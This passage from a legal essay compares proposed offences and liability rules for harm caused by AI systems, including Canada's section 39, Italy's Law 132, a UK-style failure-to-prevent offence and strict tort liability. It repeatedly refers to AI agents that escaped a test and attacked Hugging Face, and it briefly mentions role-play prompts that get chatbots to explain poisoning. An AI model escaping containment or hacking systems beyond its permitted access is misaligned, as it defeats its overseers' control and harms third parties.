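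The proposal builds on Florida's law of accomplices, which makes someone who helps with a crime guilty of the crime itself. But a human accomplice must intend the crime to succeed, and if a chatbot tells a poisoner which drugs are dangerous together, a court can't easily determine what the chatbot intended. The legislature would have to specify what the company must have known, or else make companies guilty whenever a chatbot's answers turn out to have helped a criminal.

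Nair also reports that companies would be liable for failing to address "known loopholes". This is more promising, because it requires knowledge of an existing flaw. If a company learns that a certain role-play reliably gets its chatbot to explain how to poison someone, and does nothing for six months, it has knowingly left a dangerous fault in place. But large developers constantly receive reports of loopholes, many of them minor or impossible to reproduce, so the offence would need to allow a reasonable time for repairs.

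The proposal was still at an early stage in September, and Uthmeier's office was working on it with legislators. Florida's next regular legislative session begins in March 2027.

### Section 39 in Canada

Canada came closer than most countries to a general offence. Section 39 of its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a bill the government introduced in June 2022, would have applied to anyone who made an AI system available without lawful excuse, knowing that its use was likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm or substantial damage to property, or being reckless about that likelihood. The offence also required that the use cause such harm or damage. An individual could have been imprisoned for up to five years less a day, and a company could have been fined up to the greater of C$25 million and 5% of its global revenue. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued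 in January 2025.

The mental state the section required concerned the likelihood of harm, but the offence still required a victim. The prosecutor did not have to show that anyone expected that particular patient to be hurt. The word "likely" also removed the main fault of the original GUARD Act, since a company that knew only of a remote risk would not have been guilty.

Suppose that one in 50 of the medical chatbot's harmful answers leads to a serious injury. The clinic's chance of causing one in a year is about one in 5,000, so its managers would not be guilty under section 39 even if a patient was seriously injured. The national service should expect two serious injuries a year, and the chance of at least one is 86%. If a patient was seriously injured, its managers could be guilty, because they knew that a year's use was likely to cause such harm.

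But the section referred only to the "use" of the system, without specifying how much. If it meant a single conversation, the national service would be as safe as the clinic. The same ambiguity makes "conduct" difficult in the Model Penal Code. Attaching the mental state to a risk removes the dispute about aggregation only if the statute also specifies whose risk counts and over what period.

The test gives awkward results when applied to the dose filter. If the filter prevents four in five of the serious injuries, the national service should expect 0.4 a year, and the chance of at least one falls to 33%. If "likely" means more likely than not, the managers' knowledge no longer meets the test. Over two years, however, the chance is 55%, and the managers could again be liable despite having installed the filter. Their best defence would then be that running a careful and useful service is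 a "lawful excuse", a phrase the section did not define.

Section 39 would probably not have applied to the divided lab, because nobody there was aware that serious harm was likely. A negligence offence could apply, because a competent company would have compared the error rate with the number of patients.

### Offences that need no injury

An endangerment offence punishes someone for creating a danger, whether or not anyone is hurt. Drunk driving is a familiar example. Under the Model Penal Code, a person commits a misdemeanour by recklessly doing something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". Colorado prosecutors would need such an offence if a badly flawed chatbot had injured nobody, because they could not charge attempted reckless manslaughter without an identifiable person at risk.

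Endangerment offences have two advantages for prosecutors in AI cases. First, they avoid the hardest problem of causation, because the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the dose filter would have saved a particular patient, only that leaving it out exposed people to the danger. Second, they make guilt depend less on luck. Two clinics may leave the same heart-drug fault in place, and an infant may die at one while a pharmacist catches the mistake at the other. The managers behaved equally badly, but an offence that requires an injury can apply only at the first clinic.

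The disadvantage of endangerment offences is that every useful activity creates some danger, so the statute has to specify how much is too much. German lawyers distinguish two types. Abstract endangerment offences ban conduct that is usually dangerous, such as driving drunk, even when the road is empty. Concrete endangerment offences require a near miss, in which it was largely chance that nobody was hurt. The original GUARD Act resembled the first type, except that it would have banned a product that is usually harmless.

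Italy has chosen the second type. Article 24 of Law 132 of 2025, its general law on AI, requires the government to introduce offences of intent or negligence for failing to adopt or update safety measures in the production, circulation and professional use of AI systems. The failure must create a concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to the security of the state. The government must also take account of how much control a person actually had over the system. The law came into force on 10 October 2025 and gave the government twelve months to issue decrees. Neither the offences nor their penalties will exist until a decree creating them takes effect.

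Under a decree that followed these instructions closely, a court could convict the national service's managers in cases where it would not under section 39. Suppose the chatbot tells a mother to give her baby ten times the right dose, and a visiting nurse stops her just before she does. The baby is not injured, so the Canadian offence has not occurred. But the baby was in concrete danger, the dose filter would have blocked the answer, and a competent service would have installed it. Negligence in failing to install the filter is enough under the decree, so evidence that the managers knew the error rate would be useful but not essential.

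If they had installed the filter and the baby had received a wrong dose that it missed, they would probably be innocent, because they would not have omitted a safety measure. The Italian approach therefore separates avoidable errors from unavoidable ones better than the Canadian approach does, and it does not require deciding how many conversations to count.

Singapore already has a model for such an offence. Section 287 of its Penal Code punishes people who handle machinery so rashly or negligently that they endanger life or are likely to hurt someone. It also covers people who negligently fail to guard against a probable danger from machinery in their care. The law reform committee of the Singapore Academy of Law discussed negligence offences for AI in its 2021 report on criminal liability and robotics, which made non-binding suggestions to legislators. An offence modelled on section 287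 would suit the heart-drug fault, since a tenfold overdose is a probable danger to an infant. Scattered errors at a rate of one in 100,000 would be much harder to describe as a probable danger.

The table compares the measures for which enough detail is public. For the GUARD Act, it covers the offence about sexual content.

| Measure | Who could commit it | Mental state | What must happen | Maximum penalty |
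|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act, original text | Anyone who designs, develops or offers a chatbot | Knowledge or recklessness that it poses a risk | Nothing beyond the risk | $100,000 fine |
| GUARD Act, reported text | Anyone who makes a chatbot publicly available | Knowledge or recklessness that it does the prohibited thing | The chatbot does it | $250,000 fine |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of agents | Developers should have known of the hacking ability; operators apparently reckless | A hacking incident, or an attempt or conspiracy | Prison, according to Murphy |
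| Florida's proposal | Companies with practical control | Unsettled | A crime involving a chatbot | Fines and suspension of business |
| Canada's section 39 | Anyone who makes an AI system available | Knowledge or recklessness that serious harm is likely | Serious harm or substantial damage | Nearly five years in prison; for companies, C$25 million or 5% of revenue |
| Italy's Law 132 | Producers, suppliers and professional users | Intent or negligence | Concrete danger | For the decree to set |

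### Fair warning

Critics of offences based on reasonableness object that companies can't know in advance what the law requires. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents show how careful companies have to be when they develop AI tools. This uncertainty is inconvenient in a civil case, but much more serious if an executive can be imprisoned for misjudging the standard.

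Courts have not usually invalidated offences because of this kind of uncertainty. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), Justice Holmes observed that a person's fate often depends on judging a matter of degree as a jury later will. The doctors in *Misra* lost a similar argument about gross negligence. Some AI cases would also be easy to judge. For example, a company that left out a cheap dose check used by all its competitors would have little reason to say that liability came as a surprise.

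The objection is stronger against the AI Agent Accountability Act as Yeh describes it, because "should have known" and "reasonable safeguards" sound like ordinary civil negligence. The Model Penal Code and English manslaughter law both require much worse conduct than that. Adding "gross" would limit prosecutions to cases where few people would defend the company's conduct, though it would not make the standard more precise.

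Legislators can also list the required safeguards. In France, a person commits an endangerment offence only by deliberately breaching a particular safety duty set by statute or regulation, so people can look up the duty in advance. Italy could similarly tie its offences to measures that other AI rules already require. But a list written for this year's AI agents may be useless for next year's.

### Effects on research and testing

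A second worry is that researchers will stop doing dangerous but useful work. Testing how well a model can hack requires letting it try, often with its safety filters off. A developer who runs such a test knows what the model can do. If a jury thought that "reasonable safeguards" meant filters, developers could not run these tests without risking conviction.

The wording can deal with much of this. The original GUARD Act covered people who "design" or "develop" a chatbot, so it could have applied to an unreleased prototype. The reported version covers only those who make a chatbot publicly available. The same limit would be a mistake in the AI Agent Accountability Act, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test. A better rule would treat strong containment as a sufficient safeguard during testing, just as laboratories that study dangerous viruses must contain them but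 don't have to make them harmless.

The choice of mental state also affects whether companies test for faults. A "should have known" standard removes most of the legal advantage of never testing, because a company that skipped its tests is still responsible for what a competent test would have revealed. An offence of negligence may therefore encourage testing more than an offence of recklessness, although it covers more people.

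Disclosure is more of a problem. Eastland reports that on 9 October President Trump's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately. Under a law like Hawley and Murphy's, prosecutors could use a prompt and detailed disclosure as key evidence against the company. It would add little about capability, which a leading developer could hardly deny, but it might reveal exactly which safeguard had failed and who had approved it. Congress could bar prosecutors from using a prompt disclosure as evidence of earlier negligence and still let them use what their own investigators found.

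### Judging after the accident

Jurors learn about a risk after it has led to harm, and this makes the harm look more predictable than it was. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested the effect in 1995 with a story about a city that could pay for precautions against a flood. Among participants who judged before any flood had happened, 24% thought the precautions necessary, while 57% of those told that the flood had happened thought the city was negligent for not taking them.

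Hindsight could seriously disadvantage a developer at trial. A jury that has spent a week hearing about a dead child may find it hard to believe that a risk of one in 100,000 ever looked small. This problem is worse for negligence offences than for recklessness offences, because recklessness at least requires the defendant to have been aware of the danger at the time.

A measured rate gives some protection here, since the report is dated and its number doesn't change after the accident. The defence can also ask jurors to consider the 99,999 conversations that went well. Endangerment offences could also help by letting prosecutors act on a known fault before anyone is hurt, so that jurors would judge the risk without a victim in front of them. But in practice, prosecutors seldom hear about a fault until something has gone wrong, and they tend to choose cases with sympathetic victims.

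### Recklessness as a shield

Illinois SB 3444, as introduced in 2026, would instead use recklessness to limit liability. It would protect developers of the largest AI models from liability for "critical harms", which include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. A developer would qualify if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety protocol and a transparency report. The bill does not appear to have become law.

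Under the Canadian and federal proposals, a prosecutor could secure a conviction by proving recklessness. Under SB 3444, a developer would face no liability for a catastrophe unless someone proved at least recklessness. This protection would be weakest for a developer that had found and documented a dangerous fault, because it would have known of the risk and would have to argue that taking it was justified. A developer that had carelessly overlooked the same fault would remain protected if it had published the required documents.

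## Failure-to-prevent offences and liability without fault

A prosecutor who charges recklessness or negligence still has to prove what a company knew or should have known. Some reformers would drop that requirement and make a company guilty or liable whenever its AI did serious harm, unless the company proved that it had taken proper precautions. The strictest proposals would not allow even that defence.

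### Slabe's proposal

In August 2026, a month after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Darryl Slabe of ERA Cambridge proposed a new corporate offence. A trial under Slabe's proposal would have three steps:

1. The prosecution proves that an AI system caused harm above a threshold set by statute. It does not have to prove that the system knew or intended anything.
2. The prosecution proves that the defendant developed and deployed the system. Using a system internally counts as deploying it.
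3. The company is guilty unless it proves that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm.

The rule about internal use covers OpenAI's July test. As under the AI Agent Accountability Act, a trial would examine OpenAI's precautions, not its intentions. The case would still depend on the threshold, for which Slabe gives no figure. A threshold designed for deaths and power cuts might exclude the copying of five datasets.

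The words "developed and deployed" leave out both the clinic and the national health service, because they bought the medical chatbot from its developer. The developer could be guilty even though the service's own managers decided against the dose filter. A better draft would cover anyone who develops or deploys a system, and base each one's liability on the precautions within their control.

### The fraud offence behind it

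Slabe's model is section 199 of the UK's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, in force since 1 September 2025 according to the law firm Birketts. A large organisation commits this offence if an employee, agent or other associate commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its clients. It has a defence if it proves that its prevention procedures were reasonable, or that having none was reasonable. "Large" means meeting at least two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million and more than 250 employees. The older offences of failing to prevent bribery (2010) and the facilitation of tax evasion (2017) apply to companies of every size, as Latham & Watkins' *UK Government Publishes Guidance on Failure to Prevent Fraud Offence* (2024) shows.

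All three offences depend on somebody else's crime. If an insurer's salesman lies about flood cover to win a commission, he has acted dishonestly and the insurer has only failed to stop him. If the insurer's chatbot gives customers the same false answer by mistake, section 199 doesn't apply, because the chatbot is not a person and nobody has committed fraud. Slabe's offence requires harm instead of an underlying crime, so prosecutors don't have to show that an AI model's behaviour meets the elements of fraud or hacking.

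This change makes the defence much more important. A company can reasonably aim to eliminate bribery, and a bribe is a sign of wrongdoing, but a serious injury after millions of conversations with a useful chatbot is not. Almost every large operator would eventually meet the first two parts of Slabe's test, so only the defence would separate careful companies from careless ones.

### With and without the dose filter

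Suppose the threshold is a serious injury. On the earlier figures, the lab that built the medical chatbot and runs it for 10 million conversations a year should expect two serious injuries a year without the $400,000 dose filter and one every two and a half years with it.

If a patient were injured and the lab had not used the filter, the lab would have to explain why it had left out a cheap precaution. It would probably lose if its competitors all used such a filter, but it might win if it could produce test results showing that the filter had blocked too much urgent advice. As with an endangerment offence, the prosecution would not have to prove that the filter would have prevented the injury.

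If the lab had installed the filter, tested the chatbot properly and followed up complaints, it would probably be acquitted even if an error got past the filter. The known error rate would not count against the lab, because some errors remain after every reasonable precaution.

The offence would also solve most of the problem of divided work, because no court would need to combine what the lab's two teams knew. The lab would have to show that its release process was reasonable, which would be hard to do if nobody had compared the error rate with the number of patients. So its lawyers would have good reason to want the evaluation team to send that email.

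If the chatbot without a dose filter persuaded a depressed patient to give up an antidepressant, a court might convict the lab because the lab couldn't prove that its precautions were reasonable overall, even though the filter would not have helped. That conviction would be harder to justify, and the defence should succeed if the missing precaution would have made no difference.

### The presumption of innocence

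Slabe describes the offence as essentially negligence with the burden of proof reversed. The offence is harsher than this description suggests, because a lab could be convicted for ordinary carelessness, without the gross failure that manslaughter requires.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is close. Suppose jurors think there is a 45% chance that the lab's precautions were reasonable. They must convict, because the lab has not shown that its precautions were more likely than not reasonable. Under the usual rule, a 45% chance that the defendant did nothing wrong would be enough for an acquittal.

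English courts have accepted reversed burdens of proof in some regulatory cases. In *R v Davies* (2002), a reversing vehicle killed a man working for a plant-hire business. The Court of Appeal upheld a rule requiring the owner to prove he had done everything reasonably practicable for safety. The court noted that the owner had chosen to run the business, was in a good position to know what precautions he had taken, and did not face prison. The US Supreme Court held in *Patterson v. New York* (1977) that a state may make defendants prove a defence as long as the prosecution still proves every element of the crime. Critics object that a legislature can evade this limit by moving the awkward part of an offence into the defence. Slabe's proposal moves fault into the defence in this way.

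Slabe argues for reversing the burden of proof because the company holds the evidence, but that reason supports a milder rule almost as well. The company could have to produce evidence of its precautions, and the prosecution would then have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that they were inadequate. Prosecutors would get the test reports and the safety team's emails, and a company that produced no evidence of precautions would still lose.

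The best reason for going further is that these cases are technical. If two experts disagree about whether a sandbox was secure enough, jurors who cannot follow the dispute will usually have a reasonable doubt. A rich company can always find an expert to testify for it, so under the milder rule it might almost never lose.

A reversed burden is also easier to accept under section 199 because the only penalty is a fine, though an unlimited one, and nobody can go to prison. But Slabe wants a conviction to condemn the company publicly, and a conviction is a poor basis for strong condemnation when there may be a 45% chance that the company is innocent.

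### Strict criminal liability

Some people would give the company no defence. The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* argues that the law, including criminal law, should treat whatever an AI does as the act of the company that deployed it. Where an offence requires intent, the AI's apparent intent would satisfy that requirement. One commenter replied that a man whose dog bites someone should pay the medical bills, but that it would be deranged to treat him as if he had bitten the victim.

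Another commenter defended no-fault rules because a test report doesn't affect guilt under them, so companies have no legal reason to avoid testing. This is an advantage, but Slabe's defence provides much of the same benefit, since a lab that never tested its chatbot would struggle to prove due diligence.

Without any defence, the lab that bought the filter would still commit an offence about every two and a half years. Careful and careless labs would both have criminal records, and the public could learn little from either record. Slabe also worries that convicting careful labs would deter useful work.

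American law allows strict criminal liability for public welfare offences, which mostly concern hazards such as unsafe food and medicines. Executives can be held personally liable under the responsible-officer doctrine, which comes from two Supreme Court cases. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the president of a company that repackaged drugs was convicted after the company shipped adulterated and misbranded products, although there was no evidence that he had known about the shipments. The Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four.

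In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors had found rats in the company's Philadelphia warehouse and later in its Baltimore one, and had written to Park about Baltimore. He said he had left the matter to subordinates he trusted. When the inspectors returned, they still found signs of rodents. The Court upheld the conviction because Park had the authority to prevent or correct the problem, and the trouble in Philadelphia had already shown that he could not rely on delegating it.

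Slabe cites both cases as evidence that the principles behind the new offence are not alien to American law. The cases are useful precedents for convicting someone without proof of knowledge, but they don't support the reversed burden. *Park* sets a milder rule, under which an officer who argues that he was powerless to prevent the violation has to produce some evidence of this, and the prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he did have the power.

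Slabe's other American example is the crime of failing to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, which was central to TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024. The offence punishes a company for poor precautions, but only if the failure was wilful, so it isn't liability without fault.

Park's total fine was $250. Few people would object if a similar law fined the head of the lab $250 because nobody had installed the filter, even if he had never seen the error rate. Five years in prison would be very different. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court read a machine-gun offence as requiring knowledge that the weapon was automatic, partly because the maximum sentence was ten years. A severe sentence implies that the offender did something seriously wrong, but strict liability allows a court to convict without establishing that.

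The penalties have not always been small. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg executives after salmonella from their company's eggs had made thousands of people ill. They had pleaded guilty as responsible officers, without admitting that they knew the eggs were contaminated. A legislature that wants only modest penalties for AI executives should therefore set a low maximum in the statute.

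### Hiding a danger from the regulator

Another approach is to punish companies for breaking a safety duty, whether or not anyone is hurt. Under section 24 of the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a company responsible for self-driving vehicles commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to the vehicles' safety, or fails to provide safety information that the rules require. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to mislead. The company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The maximum sentence is five years.

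Section 25 raises the maximum sentence to 14 years when the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. Suppose a company does not tell the government that its software does not account for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing, and one of its cars then kills such a pedestrian. The company would be guilty of the more serious offence unless it could prove that its failure to disclose this no longer had any significant effect on the risk.

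Applying this approach to AI models more generally would avoid most of the difficulties with known error rates. A regulator could require the lab to report how often its chatbot gives harmful advice, both for all patients and for important groups. A lab that truthfully reported one error in 100,000 would not commit an offence when one of those errors hurt somebody. If the lab reported the average but left out the tenfold overdoses of the infants' heart drug, it would commit an offence by filing the report, and the more serious offence if an infant then died of such an overdose. The more serious offence would not apply if a scattered error killed an adult, because the missing information was about a different danger.

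Long sentences are also easier to justify for false reports than for harmful chatbot answers, because an honest company can normally avoid filing a false report, while nobody yet knows how to build a chatbot that never errs. Even so, 14 years is a long sentence for an offence that does not require proof of knowledge, and it is in tension with the argument for modest penalties.

The Act also deals sensibly with two problems that AI legislation is likely to face:

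- **Companies that avoid testing.** A company can't disclose what it never measured. The Act lets the government require companies to collect safety information as well as share it.
- **Companies that fear disclosure.** The government can demand answers from a company, but prosecutors generally cannot use those answers against whoever gave them. The main exceptions are prosecutions for hiding or falsifying information. A company can therefore report a fault without writing the prosecution's case for manslaughter.

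A company may have to nominate someone to take responsibility for its safety information. If the company commits the offence, that person is also guilty unless they prove they took all reasonable precautions. Senior managers are guilty only if they consented to the offence or connived in it.

These offences were not yet in force in May 2026. The UK government's *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme* gives 2027 as the date for implementing the Act.

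A weakness of reporting offences is that a company can report its risks honestly and still be dangerous. A lab that reported its error rate and openly declined to buy the filter would not commit a reporting offence, so somebody else must have the power to make it buy one.

### Compensation without blame

Many low-rate failures may not belong in criminal court. Gabriel Weil, a Houston law professor, compares developing frontier AI to keeping wild animals. As Slabe recounts, Weil would make developers pay for any damage their systems caused, however careful they had been. This is strict liability in tort, the part of civil law that deals with compensation for injuries.

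Strict tort liability suits scattered errors well. Patients hurt despite the dose filter have no claim in negligence, because the lab was not careless. Under Weil's rule, the lab would compensate them and treat the payments as a cost of running the service. Since the late 1980s, the United States has similarly compensated people injured by vaccines without requiring proof of fault, through a fund financed by a tax on each dose. Compensating the polio vaccine's victims this way seems much better than prosecuting health officials.

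Liability without fault can also give companies the right incentive. The filter prevents 1.6 serious injuries a year for $400,000, or $250,000 each. If the lab has to pay more than that for an average serious injury, buying the filter saves it money, whatever its managers know or intend. But many patients will never connect their injury with the chatbot. If only one in four makes a claim, the average payment would have to exceed $1 million to have the same effect.

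Civil law also depends on someone being willing to sue, and Hugging Face was not. In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit, published a model bill that partly addresses this by letting attorneys general seek civil penalties. The bill would also ban forced arbitration and give victims six years to sue after discovering an injury.

Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might not work and could curtail open-source AI. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download cannot monitor or recall the copies, so it might have to pay for harm it could not stop.

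The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious federal proposal in the United States. Its sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Hugging Face attack fits that description almost exactly. Lack of intent is the main obstacle to a hacking prosecution, but it would be typical of the cases this liability covers.

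The draft would probably help patients less. Someone who asks the medical chatbot about a dose is using the service, so a court might not regard them as a third party. The draft's effect would also depend heavily on whether careful developers were liable along with careless ones. Hashim and colleagues add that most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

Europe has moved in the other direction. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people claim compensation by letting courts presume a causal link in some cases. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament were divided in October 2026 over bringing liability rules back.

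### What a conviction adds

Slabe is sympathetic to Weil's proposal but argues that criminal law can do three things that damages cannot. A conviction condemns the company publicly. A court can restrain a convicted company, for example by having a model withdrawn. It can also put the company on probation and make it build a compliance programme under supervision.

Courts and regulators can restrain and supervise a company without a conviction. California is already asking a civil court to change how OpenAI tests its models. The draft SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a dangerous release and use emergency powers to halt models almost immediately. A regulator can usually act faster than a criminal court, and before anyone is hurt. Criminal law mainly adds condemnation, which is worth most when the company deserved it.

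The offence Slabe proposes makes more sense for a lab that skipped an obvious precaution than for one whose filter missed an error. It also makes more sense than a civil claim when the victim has settled privately, because a public trial would still show whether the safeguards were adequate. Slabe does not expect many convictions and hopes mainly to change how companies behave.

British experience with the bribery offence suggests that large companies often avoid trial. Rolls-Royce agreed in 2017 to pay about £497 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors suspend the charges while a company meets agreed conditions. Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment firm with about 30 employees, was the first company to put the defence of adequate procedures to a jury. It had discovered the bribes itself and reported them to the police, but the jury convicted it in 2018. The firm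 had no assets by then, so the judge imposed no punishment.

An AI offence with the same structure could also lead to settlements for the largest labs and convictions for small companies that kept poor records. Fines can also hurt the wrong people. If legislators extended Slabe's offence to organisations that buy their chatbots, a court might fine the national health service $1 million for leaving out the dose filter. The money would come from the budget for treating patients, and the same amount would have paid for the filter for two and a half years.
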